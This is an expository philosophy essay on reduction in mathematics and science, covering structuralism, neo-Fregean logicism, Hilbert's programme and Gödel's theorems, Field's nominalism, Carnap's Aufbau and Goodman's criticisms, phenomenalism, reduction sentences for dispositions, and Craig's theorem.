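Structuralists conclude that arithmetic is about the pattern that all progressions share. Dedekind held a view of this kind in 1888, and Benacerraf proposed that numbers are not objects at all. A simple version translates "2 + 2 = 4" as "in every progression, adding the element in the 2 position to itself gives the element in the 4 position". This removes the dispute over whether 1 is a member of 3, because the answer varies from one progression to another. But if there are no infinite progressions, the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 in every progression is also true, because there is no progression in which it is false. The structuralist therefore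 needs a reason to believe that infinitely many things exist, or at least could exist, and the reduction was partly meant to provide that reason. Gómez-Torrente (2015) argues that numbers are neither Zermelo's sets, nor von Neumann's, nor positions in a structure. His premises about the essences of numbers and sets leave open that numbers are objects of some other kind.

Having many ways to define numbers as sets is harmless if we only want a substitute for numbers, as we did for ordered pairs. But a substitute doesn't answer Benacerraf's question about mathematical knowledge, because a child who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 has usually never heard of von Neumann's sets.

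### Are the axioms surer than the sums?

Benacerraf pointed out in 1973 that even if numbers were sets, his questions about arithmetic would apply just as well to set theory. Quine noted that the axioms of set theory are also less obvious than most of the mathematics we derive from them. The axiom of infinity, for example, usually states that some set contains ∅ and, whenever it contains x, also contains x ∪ {x}, the set of x's members together with x itself. Hardly anybody could be surer of this than of 2 + 2 = 4.

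Russell had the same difficulty in *Principia Mathematica*, which he wrote with Alfred North Whitehead to derive mathematics from logic. They sorted things into levels to avoid the paradox, but then needed extra assumptions to recover ordinary mathematics. One was that there are infinitely many things. Another, the axiom of reducibility, was roughly that any condition, however complicated its definition, applies to the same things as some condition of the simplest sort. *Extensionalism without Logicism* (2026) discusses the American philosopher Alice Ambrose, who objected in the 1930s that such axioms are not truths of logic and that Russell therefore had not shown mathematics to be part of logic.

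Russell and Whitehead had defended the axiom of reducibility in 1910 by arguing that our reasons for accepting an axiom are always largely inductive. We accept an axiom because many nearly certain things follow from it, nothing probably false follows from it, and we know of no equally plausible explanation for the nearly certain things. Scientists support a law of nature in the same way, by checking its consequences. Kurt Gödel also compared set theory with physics when he defended new axioms.

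This is a good reason to believe the axioms, but it reverses the justification Frege wanted. Someone who accepts the axiom of infinity because it yields the sums cannot then offer it as her reason for believing the sums. At best, the sums can support the axioms, and the axioms can support theorems that nobody could check by calculation. Benacerraf objected to Gödel that if the sums are about abstract objects, we still have no explanation of how we know them. For Quine, the remaining benefit of the reduction is that it clarifies how mathematical ideas are related.

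### The neo-Fregean revival

In 1983 the British philosopher Crispin Wright proposed returning to Hume's Principle. He and Bob Hale argued that it explains what "the number of" means, so anyone who grasps the explanation may accept the principle without further evidence. If they are right, we can use Frege's Theorem to answer Benacerraf's question about knowledge, because we can know about numbers by deduction from what we know about matching.

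But Hume's Principle, like the postulate about ordered pairs, is not conservative. It lets us prove that there are infinitely many things, a claim we can state in purely logical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this objection using Russell's own analysis of "the". On that analysis, "The number of letterboxes = the number of households" implies that there is an object that numbers the letterboxes. It is not clear why this should follow, as a matter of meaning, from the fact that each household has its own letterbox. A philosopher who doubts that there are numbers could accept the equivalence and conclude that "the number of" must mean less than it seems to.

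Pal (2026), in *The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem*, connects the two sides of Hume's Principle with published experiments on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no number words. Researchers asked adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools. When the adults could lay each balloon against a spool, they succeeded in 32 of 56 trials in villages without training and 54 of 56 in a village where a teacher had introduced number words and drilled the task. When they could not, because the spools were hidden or lay at right angles to the balloons, they succeeded in 24 of 56 trials in both studies. Pal concludes that the Pirahã can match collections but lack "the number of", a way to represent an exact quantity apart from the things counted. This is evidence that people can have the idea of matching without the idea of number. It does not settle whether facts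 about matching imply that numbers exist, since people often fail to see what follows from what they know.

The Julius Caesar problem also remains, because the neo-Fregeans have given up the extensions that Frege used to exclude him. Hale and Wright reply that numbers are a kind of thing whose identity depends on matching, while a person's identity depends on other facts, so no person is a number. Benacerraf held in 1965 that such questions make no sense, because no common standard applies to, say, a lamppost and a number. Colour, position and history settle whether x and y are the same lamppost, while whether they are prime bears on whether they are the same number. Either reply seems sufficient to exclude Caesar, but both rely on sorting things into kinds, and Hume's Principle does not tell us how to do that.

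### Bad company

The "bad company" objection is more damaging. Hume's Principle has the same form as Basic Law V, with an identity between objects on one side and a relation between concepts on the other. Wright and Hale called principles of this form *abstraction principles*, and *The Strength of Abstraction with Predicative Comprehension* (2014) also applies the term to Basic Law V. Basic Law V is contradictory, so having this form can't be enough to make a principle true.

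Requiring consistency as well does not solve the problem. In 1990 George Boolos described the following rival principle:

the parity of F = the parity of G if and only if the number of things that fall under exactly one of F and G is finite and even.

Suppose there are only three objects, a, b and c. The concepts that apply to none or two of them form one group, and the concepts that apply to one or three form another. Any two concepts in the same group differ over none or two of the objects, as "is a or b" and "is b or c" differ over a and c. Any two from different groups differ over one or three. So the principle is true if we let a be the parity of every concept in the first group and b the parity of every concept in the second, and it is therefore consistent.

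Now suppose that the objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and that every concept has one of them as its parity. We can get any concept with the same parity as F by changing F over finitely many objects, and we can list all these finite changes. So there is a list of concepts for each parity. Since there is at most one parity for each object, we can merge these lists into a single list of all concepts. But every list of concepts omits the concept that applies to n exactly when the nth concept on the list does not apply to n. So the principle is false in this world, and a similar argument works for larger infinities.

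The parity principle therefore implies that there are only finitely many things, and Hume's Principle implies that there are infinitely many. Each is consistent, but they cannot both be true. The neo-Fregean has to explain why Hume's Principle is the acceptable one.

Wright answered that an acceptable principle must not limit how many things there are besides those it introduces. The parity principle implies that there could not be infinitely many stars, although stars have nothing to do with parities. Hume's Principle implies that there are infinitely many things, but all of them could be numbers, so it leaves the number of stars open. In 2003 Alan Weir showed that some principles pass this test individually but contradict one another. Neo-Fregeans have proposed stricter tests, such as requiring that a principle can be true in every universe above a certain size. Hume's Principle passes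 this test too, but proving that it does takes a good deal of set theory. Hale and Wright reply that we may trust a principle until we have reason to suspect it, as we trust our eyes without first proving that they are reliable. This seems a fair answer to someone who already does arithmetic, but less so to someone who has just learned that Basic Law V seemed just as safe and turned out to be contradictory.

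### Recent work on Frege's logic

Philosophers also disagree about whether second-order logic is secure. Frege's definition of "natural number" refers to every hereditary concept, including those definable only by referring to all concepts. Quine thought such logic was really set theory. Boolos suggested reading "there are some concepts" as plural talk about objects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works for concepts and not for relations, which Frege needed to define matching.

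Bentzen (2026), in *Frege's logic in Grundgesetze is nonclassical*, finds that Frege's rules do not settle what he meant by one of his own signs, the horizontal. Frege meant it to turn truth into truth and everything else into falsehood. Bentzen interprets the system with three values, 0, 1 and 2, where 0 counts as false and both 1 and 2 count as true. The horizontal turns 2 into 1. Frege's axioms and rules, apart from those about extensions, all hold on this interpretation, but "if a, then the horizontal of a is identical with a" fails when a is 2. The first-order part of his logic is therefore not the standard logic that his readers had assumed. Frege's Theorem is unaffected, since the modern proof uses standard second-order logic.

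Others have derived arithmetic from a theory of abstract objects. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) describes Edward Zalta's system, in which an abstract object can "encode" a property (have it as part of its nature) without being an ordinary example of it. Zalta uses such objects to reconstruct Frege's numbers. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, Daniel Kirchner used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a derivation of the Dedekind–Peano axioms in this system. This check rules out a flaw like the one Russell found in Frege's reasoning about extensions only if the axioms are consistent, and it gives no reason to believe that abstract objects exist.

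### Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert tried to justify mathematics without defining numbers as anything else. On Benacerraf's reading, Hilbert set apart the "real" statements of arithmetic, which we can verify by finite means, and treated the rest as "ideal" additions. He compared these to the points at infinity that geometers introduce to simplify their theory. An ideal statement need not describe anything, as long as using it never leads to a false real statement.

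Hilbert thought that a proof of consistency would guarantee the truth of any theorem whose counterexamples, if it had any, could be confirmed by calculation. Take the claim that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes. Suppose someone proves it using infinite sets, but it is false. Then there are three particular positive whole numbers for which x³ + y³ = z³. We can confirm this by multiplying and adding, and the theory used in the proof includes those operations too. The theory would then prove both the claim and a counterexample to it. So if the theory is consistent, the claim is true. Hilbert wanted a proof of consistency that used only finite reasoning about the symbols on the page, because nobody doubted such reasoning.

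In 1931 Gödel proved two theorems that appear to make this impossible. Let T be any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Gödel assigned numbers to sentences and proofs, so claims about proofs in T became claims of arithmetic. He then built a sentence G that is true if and only if T has no proof of G.

- Suppose there were a proof of G in T. We could check this proof by calculation, so T would also prove that G has a proof. But this amounts to proving that G is false, so T would be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, it has no proof of G. Hence G is true, though we cannot prove it in T.
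- We can carry out the reasoning just given inside T itself, which gives a proof in T of "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that T is consistent, it would prove G. So T does not prove its own consistency.

The finite methods that Hilbert allowed seem to be available within ordinary arithmetic. If they are, then by Gödel's incompleteness theorems they cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, let alone that set theory is. The theorems also limit Frege's project, since no consistent list of axioms, whether or not we call them logic, yields every truth of arithmetic. But they do not refute Frege's Theorem, which concerns only the derivation of the usual axioms of arithmetic.

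Some of Hilbert's programme survives. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is consistent and can prove or disprove every statement in its language. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic by adding one principle to finite reasoning, induction along an ordering that continues after 0, 1, 2 and so on with infinite numbers ω, ω + 1, ..., ω^ω, ..., up to a limit called ε₀. Gentzen's proof establishes consistency for someone who finds this induction obvious, but the induction goes beyond what Hilbert would have allowed.

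Harvey Friedman later proved a result closer to the original aim. He considered a theory with infinite sets that can prove, for example, that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Any real statement provable in this theory is also provable in a weak theory of calculation, which many logicians take to capture Hilbert's finite methods. In 1988 Stephen Simpson described such results as partial realisations of Hilbert's programme. They justify a substantial part of ordinary mathematics, though not all of set theory.

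### Field's nominalism

Hartry Field gave a similar justification in 1980, with physical claims in place of Hilbert's real statements. He is a nominalist, someone who denies that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and Butterfield and Gomes call his position "mathematical atheism". He argued that mathematics is useful in science because it is conservative, meaning that if a claim about the physical world follows from a physical theory together with mathematics, it already follows from the theory alone.

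Suppose a street has exactly two households on its north side, exactly one on its south side, and no others. We can add 2 and 1 and conclude that the street has three households. We can also reason without numbers. There are different households x and y on the north side, and every household there is x or y. There is a household z on the south side, and every household there is z. So x, y and z are all different, and every household on the street is one of them. Adding saves time, but we could have reached the same conclusion without it.

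Field argued for the general claim by considering what would follow if it were false. Some physical premises P, together with mathematics, would then imply a physical conclusion C that P alone did not. P and the denial of C would be consistent, but adding mathematics would make them inconsistent, so mathematics would rule out a way the physical world might have been. Field thought that good mathematics never does this, because whatever physical things there are, we can consistently suppose that there are also sets of them.

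This helps only if physicists can state their premises without numbers. "The distance from a to b is twice the distance from c to d" seems to compare two numbers. Field would replace it with the claim that there is a point m between a and b such that the segments am, mb and cd are all congruent. He restated Newton's theory of gravity in this style and proved that we can assign coordinates to the points so that the usual numerical statements match the statements about points. A physicist can therefore calculate with numbers and translate the result back.

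Field's base contains infinitely many points of space and time, which he counts as physical. Someone who doubts abstract objects because nobody can interact with them may have similar doubts about empty points. In 1982, David Malament also questioned whether the method would work for quantum mechanics, whose basic statements are not obviously about points.

In 1983 Stewart Shapiro used Gödel's result to raise a difficulty for Field. Equally spaced points on a line form a progression, so Field's physics can express arithmetic. It therefore has its own unprovable sentence, like G but about points. We can prove this sentence by adding set theory, so mathematics does allow us to prove new claims about the physical world. Field replied that the sentence still *follows* from his physics, in the sense that it must be true if the physics is, even though we cannot prove it from the physics alone.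 But logicians usually define this kind of following in terms of sets, so Field had to treat it as a basic notion that needs no definition.

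## Reducing talk of physical objects to talk of experience

Someone who seems to see a chair may be dreaming, so she could be wrong that there is a chair, but it is harder to see how she could be wrong that she *seems* to see one. Many philosophers have therefore treated claims about experience as secure and claims about physical objects as doubtful. Phenomenalists hold that a claim about a physical object is a claim about the experiences people have or would have. Reductionists use this view to answer Ayer's sceptical argument.

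Another reason to choose experience as the base doesn't depend on its certainty. Quine thought the reduction was hopeless, but he still held that all evidence for science is sensory and that people ultimately learn the meanings of words from sensory evidence too. If so, one might expect a claim about a chair to mean no more than the difference the chair makes to experience.

### A chair in the next room

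Berkeley gave an early version in 1710. When he said that the table in his study existed, he meant that he saw and felt it. If he said so while out of his study, he meant that he would perceive it if he were there, or that some other spirit was perceiving it. In 1865 John Stuart Mill left out the spirits and described matter as a "permanent possibility of sensation".

In 1936 Ayer turned this into a claim about translation. He treated words for physical objects roughly as Russell had treated "the present King of France", so a phenomenalist has to translate whole sentences but does not have to find an experience for "the chair" to name. "There is a chair in the next room" becomes a list of conditionals:

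- If I had the experience of walking through the door, I would seem to see something chair-shaped.
- If I then had the experience of reaching towards it, I would feel something hard.
- If I had the experience of shutting my eyes and opening them again, I would seem to see something chair-shaped once more.

The list of experiences an object could give us has no end, because there is always another angle to look from. Quine did not think this ruled out the reduction, since a finite set of axioms can have infinitely many consequences.

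In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis worked out a more cautious version, in which a statement about an object implies conditionals such as "Given that I seem to see a door, if I seem to walk through it, then in all probability I will seem to see a chair."

These conditionals have to be true even when nobody is in the next room. Most of us would say they are true because the chair is there. A phenomenalist can't say this, because on her view the chair's being there consists in the truth of the conditionals. She has to accept that nothing further makes them true. This counts against her view, though somebody who already thinks that the basic laws of nature have no further explanation may find it acceptable.

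The conditionals also describe experiences with words for objects, such as "door" and "chair-shaped". A complete reduction needs a vocabulary for experience that does not depend on words for objects. Carnap had tried to build one in 1928.

### Carnap's single relation

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World"), usually called the *Aufbau*, Carnap wanted to define every concept of science, step by step, from a very small base. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ordered the steps by how we find things out. We learn about a society's religion from what its members think and do, and from its documents and buildings. We learn what other people feel from their voices and faces, and we learn about those from our own sensations. So the definitions start from one person's experience. Carnap thought other orders were possible, and that a physical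 base, such as subatomic particles, would be better for stating the laws of science.

Earlier empiricists had started from small sensations, such as a spot of colour or a single sound. Carnap took Gestalt psychology to show that whole experiences come before their parts, so he started from *elementary experiences*, each of which is everything a person experiences at one moment. They have no parts within his system. The only relation he assumed between them was remembered similarity, which holds when a person recalls an earlier experience as similar in some respect to a later one. For example, an experience with dark blue in the upper left of the visual field is partly similar to a later one with light blue a little lower down.

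Carnap then had to define qualities such as blue. If elementary experiences have no parts, blue cannot be a part of one. Frege had shown how to define something like a quality using a relation that sorts things into separate groups. For example, we can identify a model of car with the set of all cars of that model. Similarity does not sort things into separate groups, because purple resembles both red and blue, while red does not much resemble blue. Carnap's method for dealing with this overlap is called *quasi-analysis*.

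Suppose someone has six experiences. In some she sees a red light, in some she hears a bell, and in some she tastes mint.

| Experience | Contents | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 2 |
| 2 | red, bell | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | bell | 2, 4 |
| 4 | bell, mint | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | mint | 4, 6 |
| 6 | mint | 4, 5 |

The middle column shows why the experiences are similar, but quasi-analysis uses only the last column, which ignores order in time. Two experiences therefore count as similar if the person recalls either one as similar to the other. A *similarity circle* is a set of experiences such that any two members are similar and no experience outside the set is similar to every member. We can find the circles as follows.

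1. Experiences 1 and 2 are similar, and no other experience is similar to both. So {1, 2} is a circle.
2. Experiences 2 and 3 are similar, and 4 is similar to both. No other experience is similar to all three, so {2, 3, 4} is a circle.
3. Experiences 4 and 5 are similar, and 6 is similar to both. Nothing else is, so {4, 5, 6} is a circle.
4. Each similar pair lies in one of these circles, and there are no other circles.

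The circles are exactly the set of experiences with red, the set with the bell and the set with mint. Carnap can therefore define red as {1, 2} and say that an experience "contains" red if it is a member of this set.

Similar colours need not be the same colour, so in a realistic case the circles correspond to ranges of colour, and Carnap used a further step to define exact shades. He then grouped qualities into senses, on the principle that a chain of similar qualities can lead from any colour to any other but never from a colour to a sound. He identified sight by its number of dimensions. A spot in the visual field has two dimensions of position and three of colour (hue, saturation and brightness), and he thought no other sense had five. If this had worked, he would have defined sight using only similarity and logic.

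### Goodman's two difficulties

A small change to the table can make quasi-analysis fail. Suppose experience 1 includes the bell as well as the red light, so that red occurs only in experiences that also include the bell. Experience 1 becomes similar to 3 and 4, and the circles are now {1, 2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The set {1, 2} is no longer a circle, because 3 is similar to both its members, so quasi-analysis no longer identifies red. Nelson Goodman, the American philosopher who examined Carnap's system in detail in 1951, called this the companionship difficulty.

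If experience 1 is restored and experience 5 includes red as well as mint, the sets for red {1, 2, 5}, the bell {2, 3, 4} and mint {4, 5, 6} are all circles. But 2 and 4 share the bell, 4 and 5 share mint, and 2 and 5 share red. No other experience is similar to all three, so {2, 4, 5} is also a circle, even though its members have no quality common to all of them. Quasi-analysis therefore produces a fourth quality that nobody experienced, a problem Goodman called the difficulty of imperfect community.

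Carnap had already met both problems. In *Quasi-analysis*, a manuscript that appeared in English in 2022, he took twelve tones and chords, treated them as indivisible, and listed the 32 pairs that shared a note. He found seven circles. Five matched the notes c, d, f, g and a, but e had no circle of its own because every chord containing e also contained c. The other two circles matched no note. One contained the chords d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a and c-f, which have no note common to all four.

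He removed these two circles with a rule of economy, which drops a circle if the others already cover every similar pair. The rule would also remove {2, 4, 5}. If the person had an itch during experiences 2, 4 and 5, the list of similar pairs would be the same, and the rule would remove a quality that she really felt. Similarly, when experience 1 includes the bell, the list is the same whether or not 1 and 2 also include red. No procedure that uses only the list can be right in both cases. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, concludes more generally that a similarity relation between any fixed number of whole experiences cannot carry enough information to recover the qualities.

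Carnap replied in the *Aufbau* that the problems of companionship and imperfect community would not arise for someone with enough varied experiences. He added that where quasi-analysis did fail, real people would not reach normal results either. The second reply is plausible for companionship, since someone who had only ever seen red while a bell rang might not separate the two. It is less plausible for imperfect community, because nobody would think that a red light with a bell, a bell with mint, and mint with a red light had some fourth quality in common. On the first reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* reports that, according to theorems Leitgeb published in 2007, people with realistic experiences would probably still face imperfect communities.

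Goodman also found a mistake in Carnap's definition of sight, which identifies sight by its number of dimensions. On the standard mathematical definition of dimension that Carnap used, any finite collection has dimension zero. Carnap assumed that a person has finitely many experiences, so every sense has dimension zero, and the number of dimensions cannot distinguish sight from the other senses.

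### Putting colours into the world

Even if Carnap had recovered all the qualities, he would still have had to move from talk of brown patches in someone's visual field to talk of a brown chair. He represented points of space and time by four numbers, x, y, z and t, and proposed assigning colours to them. A colour that a person sees belongs somewhere along her line of sight. Among the assignments that meet this condition, we should prefer those in which colours change and move as little as possible. If I see a brown patch, look away for a minute and see a similar patch when I look back, an assignment on which the brown stayed in place is better than one on which it vanished and returned. Quine described the plan as choosing the "laziest world" compatible with our experience.

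Quine thought Carnap's method in the *Aufbau* was a good simplified picture of what scientists do, but he denied that it was a reduction. The officer's translation of "the average family" lets us replace the phrase wherever it occurs. Carnap's rules help us decide whether to accept "Brown is at x, y, z, t", but they do not give us a sentence about experience to put in its place, so the words "is at" remain undefined. Quine concluded in 1951 that the *Aufbau* fell short of a reduction in principle, not just because Carnap had left this part as a sketch.

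The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply that uses Carnap's own tools. He could have defined the colour assignment as *the* function that satisfies his rules, as he considered doing for remembered similarity elsewhere in the book. This would allow us to eliminate "is at", as Russell eliminated "the present King of France". But the description must fit exactly one function, and two assignments might satisfy the rules equally well. The reply seems to me to answer the charge that no translation is possible even in principle, but it would make whether brown is at one point depend on the best assignment of colours to every point, and therefore on everything the person ever experiences.

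Toader (2004), in *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis*, also argues that Quine's criticism of this construction fails.

### Chisholm's argument

In 1948 Roderick Chisholm, who had studied under Lewis, argued that no statement about physical objects by itself implies any statement about experience. On his view, "There is a white chair in front of me" does not by itself imply "If I seemed to look at it, I would have an experience of white."

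1. Suppose that C implies E. Adding premises never spoils a deduction, so C together with any other statement also implies E.
2. Let L be "The light here is red, so anyone who seems to look at a white thing has an experience of red."
3. C and L could both be true. Together they imply that if I seemed to look at the chair, I would have an experience of red, not white.
4. So C and L together do not imply E. By step 1, C does not imply E either.

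We can restore the implication by adding that the light is normal. But this is another statement about physical objects, so the phenomenalist would have to translate it too, and she would face the same argument. If conditionals such as E translated C, they would follow from C. They don't, so C has no such translation.

Lewis replied in the same journal issue with *Professor Chisholm and Empiricism* (1948), relying on the words "in all probability" in his conditionals. A bus may be likely to arrive on time given that it is Tuesday, but unlikely to given that it is Tuesday and snowing. Similarly, the chair may make an experience of white probable even though the chair and the red light together make it improbable. This is correct, but it makes the probability relative to C. "Given that there is a white chair, an experience of white is probable" still mentions the chair, so it is not a statement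 about experience alone. If Lewis says only that an experience of white is probable, then C and L together imply that this is false, and Chisholm's argument applies as before.

In 1950, Roderick Firth suggested another reply, questioning whether a sentence about an object keeps the same content when we combine it with others. A phenomenalist could then translate C and L together without supposing that the result contains the translation of C. This blocks step 1, but it means that "There is a white chair in front of me" has no fixed translation of its own.

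### Testing theories as wholes

Quine reached a similar conclusion by thinking about evidence. Suppose I believe there is a white chair in front of me, so I expect to see something white, but I see something red instead. Perhaps there is no white chair, but perhaps the light is red or something is wrong with my eyes. The failed prediction shows that at least one of my beliefs is false, but not which one. Quine, following the French physicist Pierre Duhem, held that in general only a substantial body of theory implies anything about experience. This view is called holism about evidence.

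Holism rules out translation only with a further assumption, since a sentence could have its own meaning even if we can only test it together with others. Quine agreed with the American philosopher C. S. Peirce that the meaning of a statement is the difference its truth would make to possible experience. If a typical statement makes no such difference by itself, it has no separate meaning to translate. One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Peirce's view of meaning, but a phenomenalist can hardly do that, because her own view is close to it.

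Quine allowed that we might translate a whole theory into one enormous statement about experience. He called this "a queer translation", because it would translate the theory but none of its sentences, and he preferred to speak of the evidence for the theory. Someone who doubted that there was a chair in the next room would then have to accept or reject her beliefs about chairs, light and eyes all together. In practice she can test some of them separately, for example by checking the lamp, but in doing so she relies on other beliefs about physical objects.

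### Richer bases and weaker links

Some philosophers think these criticisms mistake Carnap's purpose. Michael Friedman argued from 1987 onwards that Carnap mainly wanted to explain how science can be objective although each person starts from private experience. Carnap's answer was that science describes only structure. He compared such a description to a railway map without names, on which we could still identify the stations by counting the lines that meet at each one and the stops between junctions. On this reading, Carnap's project did not depend on experience being certain, but it did still depend on the definitions, so Goodman's and Quine's objections remain.

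Leitgeb changes both the base and the aim. His basic elements are particular instances of a range of qualities, such as the reddish colours in the upper left of someone's visual field over the last few moments, rather than whole experiences. He assumes two relations besides set membership. One holds when an element comes before another, and the other holds when the members of a set of elements overlap in quality. Because overlap applies to whole sets, three elements that overlap in pairs but have no quality common to all three do not count as an overlapping set, so the problem of imperfect community does not arise.

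The same relation gives him a way to count dimensions. If every two of several intervals on a line overlap, all of them share a point. This is false in a plane, where three thin strips along the sides of a triangle overlap at the corners but have no point in common. If the regions have no dents or holes, it is enough to check every three of them in a plane, and every n + 1 in n dimensions. So sight is the sense for which checking every six elements is enough but checking every five is not. This test works for finite collections, so it also avoids Goodman's objection about dimension.

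These definitions succeed partly because Leitgeb's elements are already pieces of quality, whereas Carnap hoped to recover qualities from experiences that had no parts. Leitgeb's starting point is reasonable if the aim is to connect science with experience, but it gives up the most surprising part of Carnap's project.

One of Leitgeb's proposals for colours in space and time translates "The point p is brown" as "There is an assignment of colours that satisfies Carnap's rules and makes p brown." Suppose that two assignments satisfy the rules equally well, one with p brown and the other with p green. Then "p is brown" and "p is green" both translate into truths, although they contradict each other. Leitgeb accepts that his translations need not preserve truth, since he asks only that a sentence and its translation have the same consequences for experience. He also describes breaking ties by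 dividing space and time into small cubes, listing the finitely many assignments of colours to cubes, and taking the first that does best. The order of the list is conventional, like the choice of Kuratowski's definition of ordered pairs.

This weaker aim makes the translation possible. But someone could accept the translation of "There is a chair in the next room" and still deny that there is a chair, so the translation does not answer the sceptic. Leitgeb does not claim that it does, and he says he is not reducing physical objects to experiences. His 2008 paper also leaves out words for dispositions, such as "soluble", and statements of probability.

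In *Constructing the World* (2012), David Chalmers weakened the link in another way, replacing definition with what an ideal reasoner could work out. Given all the truths of physics, all the truths about experience, her own place in the world, and the fact that this is everything, she could work out every other truth without further observation. She could tell that there is a chair in the next room even if nobody can define "chair", much as people can agree on whether something is a chair without a definition. Quine's complaint that "is at" has no translation does not apply, since Chalmers does not offer one. Chisholm's argument does not apply either, because the reasoner already knows about the light. But these starting truths include physics, so the approach does not help someone who doubts claims about physical objects.

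The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in 2026 describes Chalmers's book as the best-known recent work to share Carnap's ambition of building a large system on a simple base, while leaving Carnap's own aims aside. It also reports the conclusion of Leitgeb's 2011 journal article that all of Goodman's and Quine's objections can be overcome if the goal is only to preserve consequences for experience. Leitgeb co-wrote the entry, so this is not an independent assessment. The entry is less favorable about the original project and acknowledges further problems with Carnap's step from experience to the physical world.

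## Reducing theoretical terms to observation

A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Words such as "soluble", "fragile" and "magnetic" stand for dispositions, tendencies to react in a certain way under certain conditions. They are hard to define even when the definitions can draw on anything people can observe about ordinary objects, and not just on private experience. Physicists also use words for things that nobody can see, such as "electron". Philosophers of science called such words *theoretical terms* and contrasted them with observational terms such as "floats" and "dissolves".

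### The match that never got wet

The obvious definition of "soluble" is the following:

x is soluble if and only if, whenever anyone puts x in water, x dissolves.

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap applied this definition of "soluble" to a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody ever put the match in water, and now nobody can. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so "if someone puts the match in water at time t, it dissolves at t" is true for every t, and by the definition the match was soluble. By the same reasoning, every pebble that is never put in water is soluble too.

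When we call something soluble, we mean that it *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, considered adding "with causal necessity" to the "if", but he thought the idea of causal necessity was too unclear to rely on. Goodman later linked the question of what would have happened to the question of which regularities we may generalise from. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) connects both questions with the problem of dispositions and reports that no solution has widespread support.

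Carnap kept the ordinary "if" and moved the test to the front:

if anyone puts x in water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.

He called this a *reduction sentence*. It gives these results:

| Object | Test | Result | Soluble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar lump | in water | dissolves | yes |
| Pebble | in water | stays whole | no |
| Burnt match | never in water | none | not settled |

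The reduction sentence is true of the match whether we call the match soluble or not. Carnap proposed to settle some such cases by adding a law that if one body made of a substance is soluble, so is every other body made of it. Other pieces of wood have not dissolved in water, so by this law the match was not soluble. The law does not settle whether a substance is soluble if nobody has ever put any of it in water.

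A definition could settle the untested cases by stipulation. If "soluble" means "is placed in water at some time and dissolves then", all untested things are insoluble. If it means "is never placed in water, or dissolves there", they are all soluble. Carnap thought that scientists want neither result and prefer to leave the untested cases open until further research suggests how to settle them. They can then add a new reduction sentence to the old ones, whereas they would have to withdraw a definition. For this reason he gave up the demand for full definitions.

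Reduction sentences can also imply empirical claims, which definitions should not do. Carnap pointed out that we can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by how far it turns a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it deposits. If we adopt one reduction sentence for each method, together they imply that whenever the needle turns by a certain amount, a certain amount of silver appears each minute. This claim does not mention current and could be false, so the set of reduction sentences is not conservative.

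Carnap held that a single reduction sentence of the "if and only if" kind asserts no facts. This is right when the test and the result concern one thing at one moment, but the sentence about solubility covers the same thing at different times. If a tablet stayed whole in water on Monday and dissolved on Tuesday, the sentence would make it both insoluble and soluble. The sentence therefore implies that nothing ever behaves this way, which is a factual claim.

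### The theoretician's dilemma

If we cannot translate theoretical terms away, we may still wonder why scientists need them. Hempel began with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. But some heavy woods sink, and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which Hempel defined as weight divided by volume, is lower than the liquid's.

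Suppose that a block weighs 600 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, and that the same volume of oil weighs 900 grams. The block's specific gravity is 0.6 and the oil's is 0.9, so the block floats. But we could have compared 600 / 1,000 with 900 / 1,000 and predicted the same thing without the phrase "specific gravity". Hempel generalised the point into an argument he called the theoretician's dilemma:

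1. The terms of a theory either serve their purpose or do not.
2. If they do not, they are unnecessary.
3. If they do, they establish connections between some observations and others. But then a law could connect those observations directly, so again the terms are unnecessary.
4. So theoretical terms are unnecessary.

The third step is obvious for specific gravity, because we have a definition of it, but not for a term whose meaning reduction sentences fix only in part.

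### Craig's replacement theory

In 1953 the American logician William Craig proved a theorem that seems to supply the missing step. Let T be a theory whose axioms a machine could list, and divide its vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. Then some theory contains only the observational terms, implies exactly the observational sentences that T implies, and has axioms that a machine could recognise. Ketland explains how to build this replacement theory in *Craig's Theorem*. Craig's interpolation theorem, which we used to prove Beth's theorem, is a different result.

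1. A machine can list everything provable from T by working through all possible proofs in order.
2. It crosses out every sentence that contains a theoretical term. This leaves a list of T's observational consequences, O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on.
3. The sentences on this list may not be usable as axioms, because there may be no way to tell that a sentence is *not* on it. A sentence that has not appeared after a million steps might still appear later.
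4. So we replace O₂ with "O₂ and O₂", O₃ with "O₃ and O₃ and O₃", and so on. Each new sentence is equivalent to the old one.
5. We can now check whether any given sentence is an axiom. If it consists of some sentence B repeated n times, we run the machine until it has listed n observational consequences and see whether the nth is B. If we can read the sentence as a repetition in more than one way, we check each of them.

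Most philosophers did not consider this a real replacement for T. Even if T has three short axioms, the new theory has infinitely many, and together they amount to a list of everything T implies about observations. Nobody could write the list without having T first, and it explains nothing. Field called the procedure "bizarre trickery". Hempel also noted that the theorem holds wherever we draw the line between the two vocabularies. We could use it to rid zoology of all its words for animals, which suggests that it reveals little about observation in particular.

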